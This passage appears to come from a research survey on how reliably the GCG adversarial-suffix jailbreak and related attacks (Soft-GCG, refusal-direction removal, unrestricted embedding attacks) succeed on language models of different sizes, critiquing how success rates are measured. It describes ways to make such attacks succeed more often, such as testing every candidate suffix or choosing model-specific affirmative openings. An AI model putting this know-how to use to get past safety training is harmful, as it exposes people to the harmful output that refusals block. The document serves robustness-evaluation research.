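The usual safeguard is to convert each candidate to text and back to tokens, and to discard it if the tokens change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GCG drops this rule when every candidate in the batch would fail it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for running such attacks, found that existing programs check only the suffix, so they miss tokens that merge where the suffix meets the request or the markers that follow the user's message. Checking the whole conversation across 3,000 GCG runs caught 2% more invalid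 candidates on average. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were invalid.

Such errors can make the measured success rate too high or too low. A researcher who feeds tokens directly to the model may record a success that nobody could reproduce by typing, while one who sends the suffix as text may record a failure even though a valid suffix was available. Missed successes seem to have had the larger effect in the toolbox's own tests. Fixing this and other token-handling mistakes raised GCG's attack success rate by up to 28%, with the same model weights, requests and algorithm.

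### Low loss without success, and success without low loss

GCG assumes that a suffix with a lower loss is a better attack. The loss adds up over the whole target, but the first token matters most, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Consider a target of ten tokens and a model that always writes the most probable next token:

| Suffix | Probability of the first target token | Probability of each later target token | Loss | Start of the reply |
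|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 99% | 4.7 | Probably a refusal |
| B | 60% | 60% | 5.1 | The target |

GCG would choose suffix A. The nine later tokens look almost certain only because the loss calculates their probabilities as if the model had already written "Sure". The model is unlikely to write "Sure", and after "Sorry" it will probably go on refusing.

Liao and Sun saw this pattern on Llama 2 7B, where low-loss suffixes that failed had an unusually high loss on the first token. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a GCG run and tested them all. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either in the final sample or over the whole run.

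GCG normally returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun kept every candidate from their searches on Llama 2 7B and tested them all. On a sample of 30 requests, this raised the share with a successful attack from 20% to 76.7%. The successfully attacked requests had an average of more than 12,000 different working suffixes each. So for more than half of the sample, the original search had found working suffixes but discarded them.

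Testing so many candidates also gives the judges many chances to count a failed attack as a success, so the true gain may be smaller. But seven of the 30 requests produced no successes even after so many attempts, which suggests that the judges were not crediting attacks at random.

A suffix can also produce the target opening and still fail to get a harmful answer, so even reducing the loss on that opening to zero would not guarantee success. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the model starts to present a video on identity theft, then apologises and declines. In other replies the model keeps repeating the target phrase without answering. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, went further than any suffix can. They altered the model's output probabilities to force it to begin with "Sure, here is", and replaced words of refusal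 with their opposites as they came up. When they did this to a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, another model still classed 31% of its replies as not harmful.

Some versions of GCG stop as soon as the loss falls below a set value. If the suffix at that point makes the model agree and then refuse, the search ends early without finding a suffix that works.

A suffix can also work while the loss stays high, because the model may comply in words the attacker didn't specify. If the model would naturally begin with "Here's a guide", "Sure, here is" can remain improbable even when the suffix works very well. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, therefore chose openings for each model that it was fairly likely to write and that tended to lead to a full harmful answer. Replacing GCG's standard targets with these raised its attack success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%. The model and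 search procedure were the same, so the original 14% would have been a very poor measure of how many requests had working suffixes.

### How far results for one model differ

*Sockpuppetting* lists published success rates of 68%, 43% and 33% for GCG on Llama 2 7B, all between the 88% and 23.7% mentioned earlier. The 88% is for Zou and colleagues' universal suffix, tested on the 25 requests used to build it. When they made a separate suffix for each request, the success rate was 56%. That 32-point difference is about half of the range from 23.7% to 88%.

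Other results fall within the range or well below it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) obtained 40% in *Beyond Suffixes*, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a second experiment, Liao and Sun obtained 1% with the standard method, on a test set that deliberately included many requests on which even their improved version had failed.

| Source | GCG setting on Llama 2 7B | Requests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
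| Zou and colleagues | Universal suffix | 25 used to build it | 88% |
| Zou and colleagues | Universal suffix | 100 new | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | One suffix per request | 100 | 56% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | One suffix per request | 100 at random | 40% |
| Liao and Sun | One suffix per request, lowest loss only | 30 at random | 20% |
| Liao and Sun | One suffix per request, all candidates tested | 30 at random | 76.7% |
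| Liao and Sun | One suffix per request, lowest loss only | 100, many chosen as difficult | 1% |

Chance plays some part. A score of 88% on 25 requests means 22 successes, and with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Random variation in the replies matters less. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated its GCG evaluation with five random seeds on each of six models, and the standard deviation was at most 4.8 percentage points. The choice of suffix can matter more. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with GCG's default settings and found that they varied considerably in how many other requests they worked on, so the result of a study that reports one universal suffix depends partly on which suffix the search happened to produce.

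Much of the remaining spread probably comes from studies measuring different things under the same name. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) detects refusals by matching phrases from a list that includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so a full set of harmful instructions with a warning that the act is illegal would count as a failed attack. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) defines the attack success rate as the overlap between the reply and the target text, averaged over 50 replies. It ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps and gave Llama 2 a safety instruction that Meta had already withdrawn because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

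### What the spread does to comparisons across sizes

Scores for a single model vary so widely that scores from different papers are close to useless for comparing a small model with a large one. Running every model in one study with the same settings is much better, but it solves the problem only if those settings affect all the models about equally, and often they do not. When Eddoubi and colleagues placed the optimised tokens after the request, GCG succeeded on 94% of requests for Mistral 7B and 45% for Qwen2.5 7B. When they optimised tokens to go before the request, the rates were 71% and 60%. The gap shrank from 49 points to 11, although both comparisons used the same requests and the same judge.

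The choice of suffix had a similar effect in Zou and colleagues' tests. When each request had its own suffix, the attack's success rate was 43 percentage points higher on Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weaker safeguards, than on Llama 2 7B. With a universal suffix on new requests, the gap was 14 points.

The scoring rule can change which model appears more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues scored the same optimised-suffix attack in two ways. When any reply without refusal words counted as a success, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time on Vicuna and 94.8% on the fine-tuned Llama 2. The rates were 76.9% and 40.6% when another model judged whether the reply was harmful.

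All these models have about 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the changes. In a comparison across sizes, the same effects could create a trend, exaggerate it or hide it. For instance, "Sure, here is" might be a natural opening for a small model but not for a larger one from the same family. GCG would then succeed less often on the larger model even if both had equally many working suffixes. A researcher could test for this by repeating the comparison with targets chosen for each model and checking every candidate suffix, not only the one with the lowest loss. If the gap remained, a poorly chosen target or a discarded suffix would be a much less likely explanation.

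## Why GCG becomes harder on larger models

At least six things could make GCG succeed less often as models grow. A rougher loss surface, less reliable gradients and a larger vocabulary would each make working suffixes harder to find without removing any. A less likely target, written reasoning before the answer, and refusal spread over more internal directions could hide working suffixes, make them rarer, or both. None of the six has to remove them. (Each step also costs more on a larger model, but that doesn't explain why the same number of steps achieves less.)

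Only the spread of refusal has been measured directly at several sizes of one model family. The evidence for the other explanations comes from single models, or from comparisons of models that differ in many ways besides size.

### Final loss

If GCG's search gets worse with model size, it should end at a higher loss on larger models. A high final loss would be some evidence of this but wouldn't settle the question, because it could also mean that no good suffix exists. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), since revised to cover newer models, reports the average final loss for five models.

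| Model | Final loss | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.312 | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.485 | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.981 | 47.7% |

The success figures are average harm scores from two automatic judges, using the best of ten suffixes for each request.

The three 4B models have both the highest and lowest losses, and the two larger models fall in between, so the loss doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The loss also doesn't predict success very well, since GCG did best on Gemma even though the loss was higher there than on Llama 2. Losses from different model families aren't strictly comparable, because the models split the target into different tokens.

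The search also used only 64 candidates per step. With the usual 512, the loss on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.350 to 0.247 and success rose to 65.5%. A useful test would run GCG on several sizes of one model family with the same target and report the loss throughout each run. No published test appears to do this.

### A rougher loss surface

On a smooth loss surface, suffixes that differ in one token have similar losses, so a series of small improvements can lead to a good suffix. A rough surface has many local minima. If the surface gets rougher as models get larger, GCG's final loss should depend more on its starting point in larger models, and restarting the search should help more than running it for longer.

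Tan and colleagues offered this explanation for their results but tested neither prediction. They ran each attack with ten random seeds and reported success rates, not losses. The rates varied less between seeds on the 20B model (standard deviation 2.0 percentage points) than on the 0.5B model (3.5), but a rate of about 4% has little room to vary, so this isn't evidence of a smoother surface. They also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape a local minimum. It should help most where the surface is roughest, but they reported its results only for the 1B Llama, where success as judged by GPT-4o hardly changed.

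The closest measurement of how many restarts GCG needs covers only one model size. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked the 4B Qwen3 model while it worked as an agent with email, files and chat. GCG succeeded about 25% of the time on average, and at least one of four independent searches succeeded on about half of the tasks. If every task had been equally vulnerable, four searches should have succeeded on at least 68% of them. Unlucky starts therefore probably don't fully explain why GCG repeatedly failed on some tasks.

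Nobody appears to have repeated this at several model sizes, or otherwise measured how the smoothness of the loss surface changes with model size. The rough-surface explanation is plausible, but researchers have only asserted it.

### Less reliable gradients

If larger models have more sharply curved losses, GCG's linear estimates will be less accurate, and its shortlist will include fewer of the token swaps that lower the loss.

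Li and colleagues tested the gradient's predictions by optimising a one-token suffix for 100 steps. At every tenth step, they computed the exact loss for each of the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. The predicted and actual rankings agreed at only 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Penalising tokens with distant embeddings raised this to 0.285, so distance seems to cause some of the error.

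That figure is very low, but it describes only the order within the shortlist. The gradient may still separate the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary well. Li and colleagues don't break the figure down by model size, and Cardoso and colleagues measured gradient rankings on only one 2B model. No published measurement seems to show whether the gradient's predictions get worse as models grow.

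Some indirect evidence counts against the idea that GCG becomes harder on larger models because the gradient gets worse. Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's proposals with random ones and left the rest of GCG unchanged. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the gradient's. They suggest that the loss surface may be too noisy for local gradients to help much. If the gradient already adds nothing at 4B, a worse gradient on a larger model can hardly explain a further fall in success. But they tested prompt injection, and the gradient may be more useful for jailbreaks.

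Poor gradients also can't hurt an attack that doesn't use them. Howe and colleagues ran two such attacks on their Pythia classifiers. RandomToken adds ten random tokens to the text and redraws them until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix from left to right, keeping the seven best partial suffixes at each step. The success of both attacks varied with model size in much the same irregular way as GCG's. Worsening gradients are therefore unlikely to be the main reason GCG did worse on some of the larger classifiers.

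RandomToken's success depends only on how common working suffixes are, as in the flat toy model. Where it succeeds less often on a larger classifier with the same number of attempts, working suffixes are rarer among random strings. This is evidence that increasing model size can remove working suffixes, not just make them harder to find. However, the classifiers had no safety training, and the effect does not appear on every task.

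### Larger vocabularies

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 about 128,000 and Gemma 3 about 262,000. For a 20-token suffix, there are roughly 10^90 possible suffixes on Llama 2 and 10^108 on Gemma 3, and the number of possible swaps per step rises from 640,000 to 5.2 million. GCG still shortlists 256 tokens per position, which is 0.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary but only 0.1% of Gemma 3's.

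With a bigger vocabulary, GCG has more tokens to rank by gradient and tests a smaller share of them. This makes working suffixes harder to find, even though the bigger vocabulary doesn't remove any and may well add some. Longer suffixes also enlarge the search space, and they hampered the random search described earlier in the same way.

All sizes of Gemma 3 share one vocabulary, so vocabulary size alone cannot explain a fall in GCG's success within that family. It might matter between families, but Li and colleagues found GCG more successful on Gemma 3 4B than on Llama 2 7B, even though Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large. This may be partly because the study allowed only printable ASCII characters, which rules out many tokens from other languages and alphabets. The two models' safety training also differs, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary size.

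### A less likely target

Stronger safety training should make an agreeable opening less likely, so the token-forcing loss starts higher and GCG has further to go.

Suppose a small model gives "Sure" a probability of 1% and a larger one gives it 0.001%. The larger model's starting loss is then higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If a step lowers the loss by 0.02 on average, the search needs about 345 extra steps to close that gap. An attack that takes 300 steps on the small model would take 645 on the larger one. With the usual limit of 500 steps, the attack would fail even though a longer search would have found a working suffix.

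Safety training can also stop a suffix from working. A suffix that made "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry" on the small model might leave "Sorry" more likely on the larger one. A longer search can find working suffixes that are far from its starting point, but it can't make that suffix work again.

The gains from more natural openings on Llama 3 show that the target matters, and the starting suffix can matter too. Li and colleagues tested I-GCG, which starts from a suffix prepared in advance. On Llama 2 7B, its loss was already down to 0.567 at the start and ended at 0.108, with 89.6% success. Ordinary GCG ended at a loss of 0.350, with 58.2% success. I-GCG also adds guidance towards harmful output, so the prepared suffix may not account for the whole gain. On Qwen3-4B, I-GCG did slightly worse than ordinary GCG, so a prepared suffix doesn't always help.

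In Howe and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused far more requests before any attack, so an agreeable opening was probably less likely on them too. Checking this directly would take only one pass of the model per request to compute the starting loss, but no study seems to have published that loss for several sizes of a safety-trained model family.

### Written reasoning before the answer

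Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a particular answer then depends on everything the model might write first:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over all reasoning texts r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt + r)

GCG can't calculate this sum. Even a rough estimate would require generating reasoning for each of the 512 candidates at every step. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) calls it infeasible to optimise through reasoning that can run to more than 1,000 tokens. Its own GCG tests instead put the affirmative target at the start of the reasoning, so the model can still reconsider in the text that follows.

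Li and colleagues attacked the same Qwen3.5-4B model with its reasoning turned off and on, so the weights did not change. With reasoning on, they used a target that ends the reasoning immediately and then opens the answer with agreement. GCG's success rate fell from 77.9% with reasoning off to 30.5% with it on. The final loss rose from 0.312 to 0.733, although the losses are for different targets.

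With reasoning on, a stronger version of the attack lowered the loss to 0.487, but success rose only to 37.4%, so optimising this target better helped little. A different target might reveal many more working suffixes, or there may be few suffixes that can keep the model from refusing once it has reasoned about the request.

The effect of reasoning is large and well isolated, but it is separate from the effect of size. The two can be confused when the largest model in a comparison is also the only one that reasons, as GPT-OSS-20B was in Tan and colleagues' study. Reasoning also can't explain why attacks succeed less often on larger Qwen2.5 chat models, which don't have a separate reasoning stage.

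### Refusal spread over more internal directions

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers. A direction is a pattern of change across that list, and researchers can remove a direction by subtracting the part of the list that lies along it. Work from 2024 suggested that a single direction controlled refusal in many chat models, and that removing it made them comply. If larger models use several directions to control refusal, a GCG suffix may have to counteract more than one at once.

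In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) measured this at four sizes of Qwen3. Winninger looked for the directions along which a classifier's decision between harmful and harmless requests changes fastest, removed one, three or five of them, and sent the models harmful requests with no jailbreak. A language model judged whether the models' answers were harmful.

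| Model | None removed | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Within Qwen3, removing one direction worked less well with each increase in model size. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so the results aren't just due to damage. But the smallest model was more fragile, since removing random directions raised its rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%.

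The 14B result is ambiguous in the same way as a failed GCG search. Removing five directions produced harmful answers only 19% of the time, either because refusal uses many more directions or because the method found the wrong ones. On the 8B model, removing five directions produced harmful answers 34% to 73% of the time, depending on the method used to find them. Winninger also saw an unexplained drop in the 14B model's general-knowledge score and suggests it may be a limitation of the method.

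Factors other than size also affect how well an attack works. Removing one direction produced harmful answers 77% of the time from Qwen2.5 7B but only 20% of the time from the slightly larger Qwen3 8B. Unlike Qwen2.5, the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, which may matter more here than the extra billion parameters.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for "cones" of directions that each control refusal. Among Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, larger ones appeared to support cones with more dimensions. A plausible reason is that larger models represent each token with more numbers (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leaves room for more of these directions.

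This resembles Winninger's result but has a different implication for security. The cone experiments were designed to find directions that could each switch refusal off when removed alone. More such directions would give an attacker with access to the model's internals more options. Inferring robustness from the number of refusal directions is therefore risky unless the experiment also shows whether an attacker must suppress them together.

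An attacker using a suffix can't remove directions, only change the activations through the input. Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffixes for suppressing a second refusal direction, one largely independent of the usual one. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but there is no comparable test across model sizes. If refusal depends on several directions, working suffixes might be harder for GCG to find, or fewer of them might exist.

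### The fall to zero on Gemma 3

In July 2026 Cakar and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded less often on larger Gemma 3 models. It succeeded 100% of the time on the 270M model, 57.7% on the 1B, 33.6% on the 4B and 0% on the 12B. They did not test the 27B model. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more directions, and that there is a possible "representational phase transition" as models grow.

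The paper doesn't measure how any Gemma model represents refusal. Its experiments with the refusal direction were all on Llama 2 7B. The claim about Gemma is therefore an interpretation of the attack success rates, and a failed GCG search could produce the same rates.

The attack was Soft-GCG. Unlike ordinary GCG, it keeps a score for every vocabulary token at each of the 20 positions and gives the model a weighted blend of token embeddings. Because a blend can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust the scores directly. The blend at each position narrows towards a single token over the run, and at the end the attack keeps the highest-scoring token. A blend that works may stop working when real tokens replace it, and this loss of effectiveness could differ between models.

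Cakar and colleagues used 500 steps on Gemma, although 2,000 had given more consistent results elsewhere in their study. They acknowledge that Gemma's large vocabulary also makes the optimisation harder, because Soft-GCG has to adjust about 5.2 million scores. Every Gemma 3 model has this large vocabulary, so it can't by itself explain why the larger ones are harder to attack, but a search that already works poorly might fail completely when the target also becomes less likely.

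Results from the 4B model support the search explanation. Li and colleagues reached an 80.6% success rate on that model with ordinary GCG, compared with 33.6% for Soft-GCG, by making a separate suffix for each request and testing the ten best. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the 47-point gap doesn't show exactly how many working suffixes Soft-GCG missed, but its 33.6% is a poor guide to how many requests have one. No similar check exists for the 12B model.

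The scores for the smaller models are doubtful too. Cakar and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and they note that the 270-million-parameter model had become incoherent. When they applied the same rule to Llama 2 7B, ordinary GCG scored 76%, but HarmBench's classifier found no harmful answers. The drop from 100% to 33.6% may therefore be due as much to fewer incoherent or harmless replies as to greater resistance. The 0% at 12B is harder to explain by lenient scoring, because every reply contained a refusal phrase.

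An attack's success rate can also fall suddenly to zero without a sudden change in the model. Suppose two models always write their most probable next token, and the best suffix gives "Sure" a probability of 55% on the smaller model and 45% on the larger one. If "Sorry" has the remaining probability in each case, the attack succeeds on the smaller model and fails on the larger one, though the probability of "Sure" differs by only ten percentage points.

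Several experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

- Report the loss at each step. If it was still falling at step 500 on the 12B model, the search was too short. If the blend had a low loss but the final tokens did not, the conversion to real tokens failed.
- Run ordinary GCG on the 12B model with one suffix per request, more starting points and targets chosen for the model. Any verified success would show that Soft-GCG had missed a working suffix.
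- Measure how many directions control refusal at each size. Then remove some of them from the 12B model, while it still refuses unattacked requests, and repeat the same attack. If success rises to the level of the smaller models, the extra directions probably help to explain the failure.

Even if the last experiment confirms that refusal changes with size, the search explanation could still be right. GCG might fail because refusal is spread over more directions, even though many working suffixes remain. To conclude that the 12B model has few or none, researchers would need a search that they know can find such suffixes when they exist.

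## Testing attacks on problems with known solutions

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues ran a check of this kind on two attacks older than GCG. ARCA, like GCG, uses gradients to help choose token swaps, while GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over tokens and then samples from it. The team first tested whether either attack could make models write toxic phrases by choosing up to 30 tokens. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model whose training discouraged such language. GBDA succeeded at most 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna. These results could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to break it.

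### Rare continuations found by brute force

To find out which, the team needed problems that were known to have a solution. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put many token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", GPT-2 will probably write a closing bracket. The attack's target is then to make GPT-2 write that bracket by finding tokens to put in front of "Barack".

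The tests used target outputs that about one input sequence in a million would produce. Brute force had already found a solution to every problem, so an attack that failed had missed a solution that existed. The ARCA attack solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. When they could choose ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Random guessing with GCG's usual budget of 256,000 queries would solve about 23%.

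This kind of test estimates how likely an attack is to find a working input when one exists. Suppose the probability that no working input exists starts at 50%, as in the toy example. If an attack that finds 11.1% of known solutions fails, that probability rises to only 53%. If an attack that finds 90% of them fails instead, it rises to 91%.

These figures apply to real jailbreaks only if the test problems are about as hard, which is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that controlling a token from a distance is harder than the tasks the two attacks were designed for. But they expected the attacks to do worse on safety-trained models than on GPT-2.

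Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might break models like Vicuna. GCG soon did, succeeding on 99% of harmful requests with Vicuna 7B in tests by Zou and colleagues. Carlini's team was trying to elicit toxic phrases, while Zou's wanted the model to comply with requests. Still, ARCA's earlier 8% success rate against Vicuna was probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the robustness of the model.

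### Planting a solution

The general method comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, who applied it to image classifiers. They replace only the classifier's last layer, training a new one to separate images very close to the original from a few random images changed about as much as the attacker is allowed to change them. These few images are the planted solutions. They then run the attack being tested on the altered classifier and count how often it finds a solution.

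An attack had to succeed at least 95% of the time to pass the test, and 11 of 13 published evaluations failed. In one of them, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the images. The team found that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time. Against the real defence, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from the published 60% to 1% or less.

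The test also needs to be the right difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues measure difficulty by running a random search with about as many queries as the attack. For one defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so even a weak attack could pass the test. If the planted solutions are too hard to find, a good attack may fail.

A flawed evaluation can still pass the test. One passed because its attack worked properly but had the wrong goal. It tried to change the classifier's prediction even when that prediction was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke real defences, so an attack that fails the test can still prove that a model is vulnerable. But if such an attack doesn't break a model, that is poor evidence that the model is robust.

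### GCG on planted and hidden inputs

A 2023 competition tested GCG in a similar way. The organisers trained Pythia models to write 100 harmful strings in response to 1,000 secret trigger phrases (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Contestants received the strings and had to find the triggers. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string, and another how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. Both ran from 0 to 1.

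*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG's best run on the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.987 for the output and 0.167 for the triggers. Random guesses scored 0.14 for the triggers because of chance overlaps. GCG therefore found inputs that forced almost all the strings, but they weren't the planted triggers. This was probably an easy test of whether GCG can find some working input, because the organisers had trained the model to write those strings.

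GCG did much worse when only one input counted as a solution. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran random sequences of one to ten tokens through a model and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next token. An attack then had to recover the exact input from those probabilities. On a 33-million-parameter model, GCG recovered 11.8% of the inputs. The team's method, SODA, recovered 79.5% in similar computing time. SODA adjusts a score for every vocabulary token by gradient descent and restarts when it gets stuck.

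PEZ did slightly better than GCG here (14.1% versus 11.8%), although it never succeeded on Llama 2 in Zou and colleagues' tests. The ranking of attacks depends on the problem, so GCG's chance of finding a jailbreak may differ from 11.8%.

### Known solutions at several model sizes

Skapars and colleagues also ran SODA on larger models. The table gives the share of inputs it recovered.

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Average, 1 to 10 tokens |
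|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 85M | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 42.7% |

They conclude that model size is not a strong predictor of success. The results for the two GPT-2 models support this, but those for the two Qwen models do not. With five-token inputs, SODA's success rate was 25 percentage points lower on the 3B Qwen model than on the 0.5B one, although every problem had a solution. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, and SODA ran for the same number of steps on both, with settings tuned for each. A search can therefore do worse on a larger model in the same family even when the larger model has just as many solutions.

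If researchers knew GCG's success rate on solvable problems at each size, they could correct for this effect:

measured success = share of requests with a working input × success rate on solvable requests

Suppose GCG jailbreaks a small model on 60% of requests and a larger one on 15%. Suppose it also solves 80% of the problems with known solutions on the small model and 20% on the larger one. Dividing the jailbreak rate by GCG's solve rate on the same model gives 75% for both. If the known problems were as hard as the real requests, the jailbreak rate would be lower on the larger model only because GCG more often misses attacks that exist.

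Nobody appears to have made this correction. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because brute force takes so much compute, and Skapars and colleagues compared GCG with SODA only on the smallest model. The trojan competition included a 6.9B model, but Maloyan and colleagues experimented only on the 1.4B one. Compute is now a weaker reason for using only small models. Trying a million sequences in front of one snippet takes about as many queries as four ordinary GCG runs, although many snippets may yield no suitable target. A more recent test, which the next section covers, measures whether attacks can make models write random token sequences.

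### Warning signs of misleading gradients

Some signs of a weak attack are visible without a specially built problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. Some used operations with no proper gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

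They list five signs of this problem. The second column of the table adapts each one to a comparison of language models.

| Sign on an image classifier | Possible sign on a larger language model |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The suffix after a few GCG steps works better than the one after 500 |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A search without gradients beats GCG, though GCG wins on the smaller model |
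| Success stays below 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit | Success stays below 100% when the attacker may choose any embeddings |
| Random sampling finds working inputs where a gradient attack finds none | Random suffixes work on requests where GCG fails |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise success | Longer suffixes help on the smaller model but not on the larger one |

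The second sign points to bad gradients only if both attacks choose from the same inputs, and attacks on language models may not. If a page-long story jailbreaks a model but GCG fails with a 20-token suffix, the cause may be the suffix's narrower range of options rather than the model's gradients.

Hofer and colleagues' test was fair in this sense, and it found random proposals at least as good as GCG's gradient, but it covered only one size of Qwen3. They also cite a separate study in which a gradient-free local search matched gradient-based jailbreaks.

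The fifth sign can appear even when an attack uses no gradients, as in the random search on Gemma 7B described earlier. It is still a useful warning when comparing model sizes, because it points to a weak search whatever the cause.

A defence that shows none of the five signs may still depend on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence did not depend on misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences mislead gradients in ways that the list does not capture.

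### Attacks on images and embeddings

Text attacks are difficult partly because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. With an image, an attacker can adjust the pixels by following the gradient directly. Carlini and colleagues tried this on four models that accept both images and text. In these models, a vision network turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. The attack started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model began its reply with a chosen harmful phrase.

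The attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four models. One of them, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Vicuna had largely withstood ARCA and GBDA, but the success on Mini GPT-4 shows that Vicuna's safety training had not made it unable to produce such phrases.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked models without using an image. After a harmful request, they added vectors that did not have to match any token, and adjusted them by gradient descent with no limit on how far the vectors could move. The attack succeeded on 99.4% to 100% of requests to models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B, on which GCG had succeeded 56% of the time.

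The comparison somewhat favors the embedding attack, because a request counted as a success if the vectors worked at any step. When only the first vectors to produce the target opening counted, the success rate on Llama 2 was 68.5%. GCG's success rate also rose in this way when Liao and Sun tested every candidate suffix.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" whatever the defence. Differences between defences appeared only when the attacker was limited to part of each vector, such as 112 of the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma 2 9B embedding. The unrestricted attack is therefore useful for checking the optimiser, since a success rate well below 100% suggests a fault, but it can't rank models by robustness.

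Researchers can run this check badly too. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report that other researchers made three changes to the embedding attack used to evaluate a defence called Circuit Breakers, and the changed attack succeeded 100% of the time.

### Whether a working embedding corresponds to any text

An attacker who can only type is limited to the embeddings of real tokens, which is a serious objection to treating embedding attacks as evidence about text attacks. In a small model with 512 numbers per embedding, a freely chosen vector at 16-bit precision can hold 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 provides fewer than 16.

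In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one free vector before a text and adjusted it until the model could reproduce the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or up to 792 tokens of random words, with about 99% accuracy.

No short suffix could do this for most random texts. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 10^102 suffixes of 20 tokens, and each produces only one reply if the model always writes its most probable next token. There are vastly more sequences of 792 tokens, so almost none has a 20-token suffix that produces it. A working embedding therefore need not have a matching text of similar length. But a jailbreak may only need to force a short opening, after which the model supplies the rest. This counting argument does not rule out a suffix that forces such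 an opening.

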